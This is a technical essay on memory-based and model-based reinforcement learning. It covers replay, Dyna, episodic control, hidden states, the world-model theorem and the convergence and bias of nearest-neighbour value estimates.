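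The method improves the agent's choices by distorting its value predictions. In the colour-matching task, the predicted values in the first phase were higher than the discounted return that followed, because they included the transported value. A memory search can also retrieve a moment that had no bearing on the reward, so that the wrong action gets the credit. Language-model agents that learn from retrieved memories have the same problem. On one task with no long delay, the agent did slightly worse with the method than without it. The method was also never triggered in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent has no value to transport if it never reaches a reward, and the first reward in that Atari game requires a long and unlikely sequence of actions.

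### Options that refill

Actions after an outcome matter too, because they can change the situation that the record describes. Suppose a tray holds one piece of food. Once it is empty, it refills with probability p at each step, and the food stays there until the learner takes it. The tray is still empty after n steps only if it failed to refill n times in a row, so the chance that it pays is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

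With p = 0.2, the chance of food is 0.2 one step after a visit, 0.36 after two, 0.49 after three and about 0.67 after five. A learner that has just received food from the tray and looks up that single record would predict a reward of 1, when the true chance is 0.2. The tray is empty after every visit, whether or not the learner found food, so the chance depends on the time since the last visit rather than the last reward.

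With two trays, the one that refills faster is not always the better choice. If the left tray refills with probability 0.4 and the right with probability 0.2, a learner that always chooses left gets food on 40 per cent of trials. If it instead repeats the sequence left, left, right, the three choices yield food with probabilities of 0.64, 0.40 and 0.49, an average of 51 per cent. The right tray is the better option on the third choice because the learner has not chosen it for two trials.

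Psychologists use this arrangement, called a variable-interval schedule, to imitate foraging in places where food grows back. In *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency*, López-Yépez, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested 11 mice, which poked their noses into ports for water, and 19 people, who picked apples in a computer game without being told how the trees worked. Both species based their choices on their own earlier choices as well as on earlier rewards. In many experiments this dependence looks like a bias because it reduces the total reward collected, but here it increased the total. A record of past actions can therefore help predict reward even if it doesn't include the outcomes of those actions.

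In *Bayesian deterministic decision making*, Saito, Katahira and colleagues (2014) used the same schedule to simulate a learner that wrongly assumes its choices have no effect on later rewards. It estimates each option's chance of reward as (R + 1)/(C + 2), where C is the number of times it has chosen the option and R is the number of those choices that were rewarded, and it always picks the option with the higher estimate. When the refill rates stayed fixed, the learner ended up choosing only the option that refilled faster. With the two trays above, it would be rewarded on 40 per cent of its choices instead of 51.

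The simulated learner became more flexible when it used only its most recent choices or assumed that the chances of reward might change at any moment. Either change brought it close to the matching law, under which an option's share of the choices equals its share of the rewards. Matching is nearly optimal on this schedule. In the two-tray cycle, for instance, the left tray gets 67 per cent of the choices and provides 68 per cent of the food. Both versions still wrongly assumed that choices don't affect later rewards, so good choices are weak evidence that a learner understands how its rewards arise.

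Computer scientists call a broader class of such problems recovering bandits. In these problems, the reward from each option depends on how long ago the learner last chose it. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) points out that many standard algorithms aim to do as well as always choosing the single best option. That is a poor target here because a learner can do better by switching between options.

### Recent history in place of a hidden state

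The learner cannot see whether a tray is full, but it can work out the chances from how long ago it last chose that tray. Many problems have a hidden state like this. Two junctions in a maze may look identical but require different turns, and the only clue may be the route the learner took to get there.

McCallum, in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called nearest sequence memory. The learner stores its whole experience as one long chain, with an action, an observation and a reward at each step. To judge its present situation, it looks for earlier points in the chain with a similar history. It measures similarity by counting backwards the consecutive steps on which action, observation and reward all match. As in episodic control, the learner then compares actions by the average value stored with their k nearest neighbours,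 which here are the points with the longest matches. It updates those stored values by temporal-difference learning.

Suppose a learner took food from the tray three steps ago and has waited twice since. An earlier occasion on which it took food, waited twice and tried again matches the current situation on at least three steps. An occasion on which it waited only once matches on just one step, so it counts for less. This lower weight is appropriate because the tray had less time to refill.

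McCallum compared the method with three others on tasks that those methods' designers had chosen. In a simulated spacecraft docking task, where some sensors gave wrong readings 30 per cent of the time, it learned a good policy in under 1,000 steps, compared with almost 8,000 for the rival method. It learned two mazes in about a twentieth of the time the rival needed, and two other mazes that the rival had not solved. It needed about 15 trials instead of 100 to learn a task in which a robot fetched cups.

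McCallum attributes the speed mainly to the raw records. A learner that doesn't yet know which situations to distinguish will average some experiences into the wrong state, and it cannot separate them later. If it stores each experience separately, it can reinterpret old experiences once it learns which situations differ. This is a stronger reason to store records than saving a few trials in a familiar environment.

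The algorithm's weakness is that it treats every difference in history as equally important. In the tray example, an occasion when the learner found the tray empty, waited twice and tried again is as informative as one when it found food first. But the rewards differ, so the match stops after two steps. An occasion with three waits also matches on two steps, although the tray had longer to refill. McCallum thinks the method sometimes settled for a good but not optimal policy mainly because it cannot separate relevant from irrelevant differences.

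For some problems, no fixed window of recent steps is long enough, also. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) gives an example with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the learner one place left or right at random, or leaves it where it is if the move would take it past the end. The action "reset" takes it to the far right. The learner observes 1 if it resets when it is already at the far right, and 0 otherwise. The chance of a 1 therefore depends on how many times the learner has floated since the last reset. If the window contains only floats, the learner can't tell whether there were more before them.

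Littman and colleagues replace the record of the past with predictions about the future. A predictive state representation consists of the probabilities of a few chosen tests. Each probability is the chance that the learner would observe certain outcomes if it took certain actions. Two tests are enough here: the chance of a 1 if the learner resets now, and the chance if it floats once and then resets.

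| Floats since last reset | Chance of a 1 on resetting now | Chance of a 1 after one more float |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

No two rows are the same, so the learner can identify its row from the pair of numbers. Another float moves it down a row and a reset returns it to the top, so it can predict perfectly without remembering the individual actions.

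Moving between rows this way requires a nonlinear update. With a simpler linear update, the example needs five tests. Littman and colleagues proved that a linear representation never needs more tests than the smallest conventional model of the same problem has hidden states. They left open how a learner would discover good tests from experience. A learner that can predict observations also cannot always predict rewards. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) shows that these representations can express only some of the reward functions possible with a finite number of hidden states.

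Sometimes the environment preserves the relevant history. A folded page, for example, shows that someone has been reading. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) proved that if a present observation guarantees that some earlier one occurred, the learner can drop at least one observation from its history without predicting the next observation any worse. In one of their experiments, where programs had to find a goal on a grid, a program with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path.

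### Habits that look like planning

A learner that uses recent outcomes to infer a hidden state can be hard to distinguish from one that plans, even in the two-step task, which psychologists use to tell them apart. On each trial, the subject chooses action A or B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but on 30 per cent of trials the chosen action leads to the other state. The subject then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward drift slowly over time.

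Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in b by a rare transition and receives a reward. The running average for A goes up, so a learner that relies on it tends to choose A again. A planner raises its estimate of b's value and tends to switch to B, which usually leads there. Researchers therefore measure how often subjects repeat a choice after each combination of transition and outcome.

Planning brings hardly any benefit in the original version of the task. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulated both kinds of learner at their best settings, and each received a reward on about 56 per cent of trials. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* led to the same conclusion. Animals are unlikely to put effort into a strategy that gains them nothing, so Akam and colleagues examined a simplified task in which planning helps more. It had no second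 choice, and common transitions occurred 80 per cent of the time. One state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner received a reward on 65 per cent of trials, and the learner that used a running average received one on 59 per cent.

The change created two problems. First, the running-average learner now seemed to plan, although its updates ignored the transitions. When it strongly preferred one action, that action was usually the right one, and right choices produce more rewards after common transitions and fewer after rare ones. The outcomes that should make a planner repeat its choice therefore tended to occur when this learner already strongly preferred that choice. Akam and colleagues removed the false signal by including in the analysis whether the previous choice had been correct.

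That correction did not help with the second problem, a simple habit in which the learner treats the last trial's result as a cue. It chooses A after a reward in state a or no reward in state b, and B after a reward in state b or no reward in state a. It can learn these four responses by trial and error and never has to change them when the good state swaps. Except near the swaps, the habit picks the better action 80 per cent of the time, which yields a reward on about 60 per cent of all trials. It also switches after a rewarded rare transition, as a planner would.

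The habit can be told apart from planning because it depends only on the most recent trial, while a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials. A more elaborate version removes this difference by using a series of outcomes to estimate which state is currently the good one, then responding with a fixed action. In the simplified task, it earned about as much as the planner. Akam and colleagues do not classify it as model-based, because it never predicts which state an action will lead to. They could distinguish it from planning by fitting both models to the choices, but they did so with simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, whereas people usually complete about 200.

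They doubt that such habits explain most of the results from people, who are usually told how the task works and have little time to discover the pattern in 200 trials. The concern is greater for animals because they train for much longer. One solution is to change which action usually leads to which state during the experiment. A reward in state a then no longer always favours the same action, so a fixed response to it stops working. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task for mice with such reversals, which the researchers included partly to rule out these habits.

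## Is a complete store of experience already a model?

The learner can store its ten visits to door A in two ways. A store of returns has ten entries for the corridor, each with the reward that eventually followed. A store of single transitions has twenty entries: ten steps from the corridor to the room, which gave no reward, and ten lever actions, each with its own reward. The second store contains all the information in a model made of counts, so a learner that keeps it may already effectively have a model. The two stores lead to different predictions when a reward changes.

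### When the lever stops paying

Suppose the lever breaks and pushing it no longer gives a reward. Someone places the learner directly in the room five times, so it doesn't use door A. Each time, it pushes the lever and gets no reward. Then it returns to the corridor and has to choose a door.

In the store of returns, the entries for door A are unchanged because the learner didn't go through the door. Even if it considers only the visits on which it pushed, the average return is still 0.8, so it chooses A over door B, with its 0.5, and will now get nothing.

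The store of transitions contains ten pushes, four of which were rewarded, so a push is worth 0.4. A pull is worth 0. Door A leads to the room, so it is also worth 0.4, and the learner chooses B. The old records of walking through the door are still correct, and the learner only has to combine them with the new records from the room.

The estimate of 0.4 is still too high, because the four old rewards count as much as the recent failures. A model that counts every push would give the same 0.4. To get closer to the true value of 0, either learner would have to discard old experience or give it less weight.

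In temporal-difference learning without a store, the unrewarded pushes lower the learner's estimate for pushing, but its estimate for door A stays the same until the learner next goes through that door.

### Experience replay and Dyna

In experience replay, the learner updates its estimates using stored transitions. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, the learner builds a model from its experience and updates its estimates using transitions the model generates.

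*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) describes experience replay and Dyna as one procedure. The learner takes M actions in the environment and saves what happens, then makes P further updates without acting. For each of these updates, it picks a state and an action it has met before, obtains a reward and a next state, and applies its usual update rule. Replay reads the reward and next state from the store, while Dyna gets them from the model. The original DQN used M = 4 and P = 32. The paper defines planning as any computation that improves predictions or behaviour without new data, so replay counts as planning.

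The extra updates help most when rewards are rare. Suppose a maze gives a reward only at the exit, 20 steps from the start, and all the learner's estimates begin at zero. With one temporal-difference update per step, the first successful trip raises only the estimate for the last step. The second trip also raises the estimate for the step before it, and it takes 20 trips for the reward to affect the estimate at the start. With enough extra updates, one successful trip can be enough to change the estimate at the start. When van Hasselt and colleagues compared replay with Dyna in a small grid, both methods learned faster, at a similar rate, as the number of updates per step increased.

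### Why the updates can be identical

The store now has ten pushes, four of which paid. If the learner replays one at random, it has a 40 per cent chance of drawing one that paid. A model built by counting also gives a push a 40 per cent chance of paying, so a transition it generates is equally likely to include a payment. The same is true of every state and action, so the learner gets the same mix of transitions from either source.

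If the learner averages over all its stored transitions at once, the match is exact. For a step size of 1, the update for a state s is

V(s) ← (1/N(s)) Σ [r + γV(s′)] = Σ (N(s, s′)/N(s)) [r̄(s, s′) + γV(s′)]

The first sum, which is replay, runs over every stored transition that starts in s. The second, which is planning with a model built from counts, groups those transitions by the next state s′. N(s) is the number of transitions from s, N(s, s′) is the number of those that led to s′, and r̄(s, s′) is their average reward. The web essay *Batch TD(0) as Dynamic Programming on the Empirical MRP* works through this algebra.

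With smaller steps, the two methods still end at the same values. Sutton proved in 1988 that repeated temporal-difference updates over a fixed batch of experience converge to the values that would be correct if the counted model were the true environment. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues, 2020) extended the proof to problems with discounting and rewards at every step. Convergence requires a small enough step size and linearly independent state descriptions, which is the case when each state has its own entry in a table.

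In *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, Vanseijen and Sutton (2015) proved the stronger result that a model-based method and a model-free method with replay can produce exactly the same sequence of value estimates, not only the same final ones. They also designed a replay method that can imitate a range of others, from temporal-difference learning without a model to a version of Dyna. They conclude that replay makes the distinction between model-based and model-free learning less clear. Replay can be seen as a way to learn without a model or as a way to use the stored experience as one.

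The choice between them is then partly about storage and computing time. A counted model stores the ten walks through door A as one line with a count of 10, so each round of updates has less to process. If every transition in the store is different, counting takes time but saves nothing. *Batch TD(0) as Dynamic Programming on the Empirical MRP* tests this with 6,000 transitions on a grid of 65,536 cells, where the environment sometimes moves the learner to a random cell. As these jumps got longer, fewer transitions repeated and the advantage of the counted model shrank.

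The proofs cover only predictions for a fixed policy, with values stored in a table or computed by a linear formula. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the proofs do not extend easily to neural networks or to a learner that is improving its policy.

Replay also weights actions by how often they occur in the store. Suppose the room is to be valued under a policy that pushes or pulls with equal probability. With a working lever, the true value is 0.4. If the learner pushed on seven of its ten visits and six of those pushes were rewarded, replay gives the room a value of 6/10, or 0.6. Replay does not use the policy's equal probabilities, even though they are available to the learner.

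Pavse and colleagues correct for it with importance sampling, using each action's share of the store in place of the old policy's probability. A push gets a weight of 0.5/0.7 and a pull gets 0.5/0.3. The estimate falls to 0.43, and the remaining error arises because six of the seven pushes happened to pay. In three test problems, the correction gave a lower squared error than ordinary temporal-difference learning. A model that counts the outcomes of each action separately can make the same correction by using the policy's own probabilities to compute the value.

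### An early "memory-based" method that builds a model

In the early 1990s, Moore and Atkeson used "memory-based" in *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning* to describe a method that counts all its past transitions, estimates their probabilities and computes values from those probabilities. In the terms used here, its predictions are model-based. Moore and Atkeson called it memory-based because it uses all its previous experience, whereas temporal-difference learning discards each observation after one update.

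Their algorithm, prioritised sweeping, sets the order for recomputing values. It keeps a list of each state's predecessors, the states that have led to it. When a state's value changes, the algorithm gives each predecessor a priority equal to the size of the change multiplied by the probability of the transition. It then recomputes the value of the state with the highest priority, and continues until it runs out of time or of states to update. When the lever breaks, the value of the room falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Door A always leads to the room, so the corridor gets a priority of 0.4 and is recomputed next. Random replay would eventually reach the same transition, but in a large maze most of its updates would be in places where nothing had changed.

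Moore and Atkeson first tested prioritised sweeping on a prediction problem with 500 states and 16 possible end points, each either black or white. The learner had to estimate the chance of finishing at a white end point from every state. In one run, temporal-difference learning needed 100,000 observations to reduce its typical error to 0.1, while a method that recalculated everything from the counted model after each observation needed only 3,000. But full recalculation handled only 1,000 observations in 300 seconds, compared with 250,000 for temporal-difference learning. Over ten further problems, the average error after 300 seconds was 0.23 for full recalculation, 0.079 for temporal-difference learning and 0.021 for prioritised sweeping.

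Prioritised sweeping also helped in choosing actions. In a maze with 4,528 states, it needed 59,000 observations before 98 per cent of its decisions were the best possible, while a version of Dyna needed 245,000. Both updated ten states per observation and explored by assuming that unfamiliar places were good. The gap was smaller when half of the learner's actions went astray at random, with prioritised sweeping needing 200,000 observations and Dyna 310,000. Since both programs had a model, the difference came from how they used their computing time.

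### Replay against a learned model on Atari

Programs for large problems can't count transitions between pictures that almost never repeat, so they usually train a neural network to predict the next picture and the reward. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that such a network adds little if it is used only as a substitute for replay. For situations the program has already met, a perfect network's predictions would match the store. An imperfect network's predictions are less accurate than the stored records and take longer to produce.

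It can also make learning unstable. Suppose a program with one adjustable weight, w, estimates the value of state x as w and the value of state y as 2w. Every reward is 0, so w should be 0, but it starts at 1. A faulty model predicts that x leads to y, although y doesn't occur in the store. With a discount factor of 0.9, each update moves the value of x from w towards 1.8w, which increases w and therefore the value of y. The program never starts an update from y, so nothing corrects the error. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8 per cent per update and passes 2,000 within 100 updates.

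Real transitions from complete episodes don't have this problem. If the learner had reached y, the store would also contain what happened next, and replaying that would pull w back down. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that temporal-difference learning with linear value estimates is stable if it replays transitions sampled uniformly from complete episodes, but can diverge if a learned model supplies the next states.

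Van Hasselt and colleagues then tested the argument against SimPLe, a 2019 program by Kaiser and colleagues that learned to play Atari games entirely from transitions generated by a neural-network model. In the published comparison, SimPLe had done better than Rainbow DQN, an improved version of DQN that uses replay. But Rainbow DQN's settings were designed for 50 million actions, and the comparison allowed only 100,000. Van Hasselt's group made Rainbow DQN replay a batch of 32 transitions after every action instead of every fourth. They also started replay after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and used returns that added up 20 rewards instead of three.

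| | SimPLe | Rainbow DQN with the new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in each game | 102,400 | 100,000 |
| Transitions from the model or the store | 15.2 million | 3.2 million |
| Actions needed to match SimPLe's final median score | 102,400 | about 70,000 |
| Final median score relative to SimPLe | – | about 25% higher |

The replay program scored higher in 17 of the 26 games, with about a fifth as many generated or replayed transitions and less computation for each. Rainbow DQN performed much worse with the original settings. The experiment therefore shows that the learned model's earlier advantage was due to an undertrained competitor, but not that replay is better than every use of a model.

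Programs with models have since achieved the best scores on these games. EfficientZero V2, for example, has higher mean and median scores than BBF, the model-free program that relies on heavy replay. This fits part of the 2019 argument, because van Hasselt and colleagues expected models to be useful for searching through possible futures before acting, as EfficientZero V2 does. But EfficientZero V2 also uses its model to compute better training values for old experience. Van Hasselt and colleagues were more doubtful about looking ahead with a model to train value estimates, so these results count against that part of their view.

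### What a model can add

A learner that joins stored transitions can predict the results of some action sequences it has never tried. But it can't predict the result of an action it has never taken in a given state. A model built from transition counts can't either, because its count for that action in that state is zero.

To predict outcomes it has not observed, a learner has to assume that different situations work alike. For example, a grid of 10 by 10 cells with four possible moves has 400 combinations of cell and move. A model built from counts requires at least one observation of each combination. A model based on the assumption that each move has the same effect everywhere requires only four observations, one in each direction, and correctly predicts 360 of the 400 combinations. It is wrong about the 40 moves that run into the outer walls. The assumption greatly reduces the experience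 needed but introduces errors that no record in the store contains. A similarity rule, as in kernel-based reinforcement learning, adds the same kind of assumption to a store.

A learner that can predict what happens in unfamiliar situations can plan from wherever it is. The store will rarely contain its current situation, and even then will include only the actions the learner took there. In a grid with four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues had a learner use a model to search several moves ahead and ordinary value estimates for the states at the end of the search. It needed fewer steps to complete 100 episodes when it searched further ahead. Model errors may also do less harm when the learner plans from its current situation. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the learner goes there, finds a wall and records a real transition that corrects the model.

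A learner can also run a model backwards to infer which state and action could have led to the present one. If the model is wrong, the learner updates the value of an imagined earlier state that may not resemble any real one, which does less damage than updating a real state's value from a false prediction. In the four rooms, backward planning led to faster learning than making one-step predictions forward from stored states. It was about as good as replay early on but slightly worse later. Van Hasselt and colleagues suspect this was because the likely previous action depends on the learner's policy, which had changed since the early episodes.

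*Organizing Experience* (2018) describes a model that makes it easy to sample the states that lead to a given state, which helps a change in that state's value spread quickly to them. The model is built partly from stored experience and works in problems with continuous states. It outperformed replay, and its advantage grew in larger problems with random transitions.

### Competence at many goals

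A model makes changes in reward easier to handle, but a sufficiently well-trained learner might do without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals does need an internal model, because its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment works.

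The agent in their theorem receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem also requires that

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe which one it is in;
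- the agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions;
- the transition probabilities stay fixed over time;
- the agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

If P is the true probability of some transition, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

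The proof uses goals that offer the agent two incompatible alternatives, and the agent has to commit to one of them with its first action. For the lever, the alternatives might be to receive at most k payments from 100 pushes or to receive more than k. If a push pays with probability 0.8, an agent that always picks the more likely alternative will choose "more than k" for every k up to 79, and "at most k" from 80 onwards. Dividing the k at which it switches by 100 gives the probability of 0.8, even if the agent cannot state that number. An agent that makes mistakes may switch at a slightly different k, so the estimate is less exact.

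For an agent that achieves goals only half as often as the best possible agent, the maximum error for P = 0.8 is 0.25 if n is 11 and 0.08 if n is 101. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs an accurate model for long sequences of sub-goals. Rare transitions are an exception: if P is 0.001 and n is 101, the maximum error is 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about that transition.

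The theorem doesn't extend to short-sighted agents, which Richens and colleagues also considered and whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its choices place no useful limit on the transition probabilities, because we can infer from them which action is more likely to succeed but not how likely it is to succeed. The theorem also doesn't apply to a learner with only one fixed goal, such as one that stores the returns of two doors and always picks the door with the higher return.

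The theorem concerns the information that the agent's choices reveal, not how the agent stores it. An agent could meet the conditions with a neural network, a table of counts or a complete store of transitions from which it computes each choice. By this standard, a complete store of transitions can serve as a model if the agent can use it for many different goals. A store of returns from a single task cannot, because it doesn't record where each action led.

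### Stored facts inside a learned model

A program can also use a store and a model for different jobs. In *Perception into Imagination*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a program that stores where it has seen landmarks and uses a learned model to predict what will happen if it moves. The program is based on DreamerV3, which trains its policy on sequences of events generated by its model.

A remembered position soon becomes misleading unless the program updates it. If a landmark is four steps ahead and the program imagines turning right, the landmark is then four steps to its left. At every imagined step, the program predicts its own movement and recalculates the landmark's direction and distance. It gives the result to the parts of the network that choose actions, estimate values and predict rewards. The program can then predict a reward for reaching a target it cannot currently see.

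Li and colleagues tested the program in two kinds of maze where it had to reach one target after another. They varied whether the program updated its remembered position during imagined movement and whether the reward predictor received that position. All four versions below had the same information about what they had seen and the same additional training in predicting rewards several steps ahead.

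| Remembered position during imagined movement | Given to the reward predictor? | Return in Memory Maze (9 × 9) | Return in MiniWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No | 17.18 | 18.52 |
| Unchanged | Yes | 12.08 | 3.37 |
| Updated | No | 19.69 | 20.83 |
| Updated | Yes | 25.20 | 21.83 |

Giving the reward predictor the position made the program much worse when the position stayed the same, because the predictor received the landmark's old direction after the program had imagined turning away. Giving it an updated position improved the return in Memory Maze, but the difference of 1.00 in MiniWorld could be due to chance. In a larger Memory Maze of 13 by 13 cells, the full program's return was 30.37, compared with 18.98 when the reward predictor did not receive the position.

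Before training the program on reward, Li and colleagues trained its landmark detector and movement estimator on separate data, with correct answers from the simulator. They also specified how a landmark's direction changes when the program moves, so the method depends on designers knowing how the stored facts change.

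## Do memory-based predictions become accurate with more experience?

Memory-based predictions can approach the true rewards as records accumulate, but only if the rewards stay the same over time, the learner keeps trying every action that matters, and it can tell apart situations with different rewards. If it predicts from similar situations, the ones it uses must also become more similar to the current one as records accumulate, and it must average over more and more of them. When one of these conditions fails, extra experience may not help, and in one case it makes the prediction worse. Running averages and learned models can fail in many of the same ways.

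### Bias and variance

Suppose many learners each push the lever ten times and average the outcomes. Each push gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, so by chance some learners average 0.7 and others 0.9. Variance measures the spread of these estimates. Bias is the gap between the average of all the estimates and the true value, which is zero here. The typical chance error of one learner's estimate (the standard deviation) is 0.4/√n after n pushes, or 0.13 after ten pushes and 0.04 after 100.

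Averaging over neighbours adds bias because their expected rewards differ from that of the current situation. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the expected reward at each point equals its position. Actual rewards vary randomly around the expected reward with a standard deviation of 0.5. The learner is at 0, where the expected reward is 0. Its records are evenly spaced along the line, and it averages the rewards from the nearest ones.

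| Records in the store | Neighbours averaged | Bias | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| 8,000 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| 8,000 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The nearest record comes from almost the right place, but its reward is mostly chance. Averaging all 1,000 records removes most of the chance error, but the result describes the whole line rather than the place being predicted. If the store grows to 8,000 records, still averaging 100 neighbours leaves the chance error unchanged, and still averaging a tenth of the store leaves the bias unchanged. Both errors shrink only if the number of neighbours grows, but more slowly than the store. Here, averaging 400 of 8,000 records instead of 100 of 1,000 halves both errors.

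### A convergence result

Zhao and Lai (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, proved that the same approach works when the learner has to predict returns over a sequence of actions. Their method keeps every transition and estimates the value of an action from the k most similar records of that action:

q(s, a) = (1/k) Σ [rⱼ + γ max q(s′ⱼ, a′)]

This is Ormoneit and Sen's kernel-based formula with equal weights for the k nearest records and no weight for the rest. The learner applies it repeatedly until the values settle. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't change, and that

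- the expected reward is bounded and changes gradually from one state to the next;
- the probabilities of the next states also change gradually;
- the chance variation in rewards averages out to zero and is rarely extreme;
- the learner takes every action with at least some fixed probability, whatever state it is in;
- within a fixed number of steps, it has a reasonable chance of getting from any state to the neighbourhood of any other.

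Let T be the number of records and d the number of dimensions of the state, such as two for a position on a floor. If k grows in proportion to T^(2/(d+2)), the largest error in any state shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)). To halve the error, the learner therefore needs about 2^(d+2) times as many records, which is eight times as many in one dimension, 16 times in two and 4,096 times in ten.

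Model-free episodic control uses keys of 64 numbers, for which the factor would be about 7 × 10¹⁹. Game screens probably vary in far fewer than 64 independent ways, so the real data requirement should be much lower. Longer horizons also require more data. In two dimensions, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data requirement in Zhao and Lai's bound by 10,000.

The problem of dimensions also affects model-based prediction. Shah and Xie (2018) proved in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* that for any reinforcement learning algorithm, there is some problem with this kind of gradual change where the data needed grow at least as fast as 1/ε^(d+2), where ε is the permitted error and d is the number of dimensions. Zhao and Lai explain why with a case in which the next state has the same distribution whatever the learner does. Learning the transitions doesn't help there,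 and the learner still has to find out the reward in every part of the state space. A learner can do better only by assuming more than gradual change, for instance that a move has the same effect everywhere.

The requirement to keep revisiting every state can be just as hard to meet. Shah and Xie describe a row of states in which every step has a one-half chance of sending the learner back to the start. With 20 states, even a learner that always tries to advance needs about a million steps on average to reach the last one. Until then, it has no record of the last state, no running average for it and no counts from which to build a model.

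Zhao and Lai showed that if the state space is unbounded, the error can't become small everywhere, because some remote states will always have too few records. But if the learner visits remote states rarely enough, the average error, weighted by how often the learner visits each state, still falls at the same rate as in a bounded space.

### Keeping the highest return

Model-free episodic control stores the highest return, not the average. After n pushes of the lever, the expected value of the highest outcome is

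1 − 0.2ⁿ

Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pushes and 0 otherwise, and the learner predicts the highest reward it remembers. The prediction averages 0.8 after one push, 0.96 after two and 0.9997 after five. With more pushes, its variance falls toward 0, but its bias grows from 0 toward 0.2. The bias can be much larger when rewards are rare. If the lever gives a reward of 1 on only 1% of pushes, the prediction after 100 pushes averages 0.63, although the average reward is 0.01.

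*Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which this leads to a permanently bad choice. One action always returns 10. The other returns −10 or 20 with equal probability, so it averages 5. Once the learner receives 20, it stores that number as the risky action's value and prefers that action from then on, earning 5 less per trial on average. Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that updates towards the value of the best next action, eventually learns the correct values of 10 and 5.

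*Model-Free Episodic Control* notes that its rule is unsuitable for environments with randomness, because a stored value can never fall. It also reports that storing each new return directly, instead of keeping the highest, did worse in preliminary experiments. This is probably because the games used had no randomness, so the program could achieve the highest return again.

Hu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call an environment nearly deterministic with parameter μ if the highest return possible after any action exceeds the value of that action under the best policy by at most μ. For the lever, μ is at least 0.2, because a push can yield a reward of 1 but has a value of 0.8. They proved that a tabular version of their method, which also favours the best returns, converges to the correct values when all transitions are certain,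 which makes μ zero.

Averaging the returns removes the bias, but the average includes returns from before the learner improved its policy. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* describes a compromise. The program averages when it writes to the store, moving several neighbouring entries towards each new return. When it reads, it chooses at random between a weighted average of the neighbours and their highest value, so it keeps some of the optimism.

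Neither a running average of outcomes nor a model made of counts has this bias, but both can have a milder version of it when the learner picks the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose the learner can push the lever or take a guaranteed reward of 0.5, and it has pushed once. With probability 0.8, the push gave a reward of 1, and the learner values the choice at 1. Otherwise, it values the choice at 0.5. The expected estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the better option, pushing the lever, is worth 0.8. This error fades as the learner pushes more often, because its estimate for the lever becomes more reliable.

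Hu and colleagues reduce overestimation by using one estimate to choose the option that looks best and a separate estimate to value it. If the learner uses one push to choose and a second, independent push to value the lever, the expected estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. This is too low because the first push sometimes leads the learner to choose the wrong option. Hu and colleagues accept some underestimation because their method passes values back along whole sequences of actions, which would spread an overestimate to many earlier states.

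*Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (2017) notes that it is unclear under what conditions episodic control converges to a nearly optimal solution. It compares episodic control with prioritized sweeping, Moore and Atkeson's model-based method, modified to reset its model after every episode. The two methods required similar amounts of computation. They learned equally fast from the same data in problems without randomness where only one route leads to each state, and the model-based method learned faster in other problems.

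### Rewards that change

Suppose an option has given a reward of 1 on each of 100 occasions and then stops giving rewards. After m failures, the equal average of all the records is 100/(100 + m), so it takes 100 failures to fall to 0.5. After 10,000 rewards, it would take 10,000 failures. A running average with a step size of 0.1 loses a tenth of its value with each failure and falls to 0.48 after seven, whether the option gave 100 rewards or 10,000. A prediction that uses the highest recorded return stays at 1 however many failures follow.

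The drawback of this speed is that the running average's chance error never goes away. With a step size of 0.1, it is about as noisy as an equal average of 19 outcomes. For the working lever, its typical error is 0.09 even after thousands of pushes, whereas an equal average of 1,000 outcomes has a typical error of 0.013.

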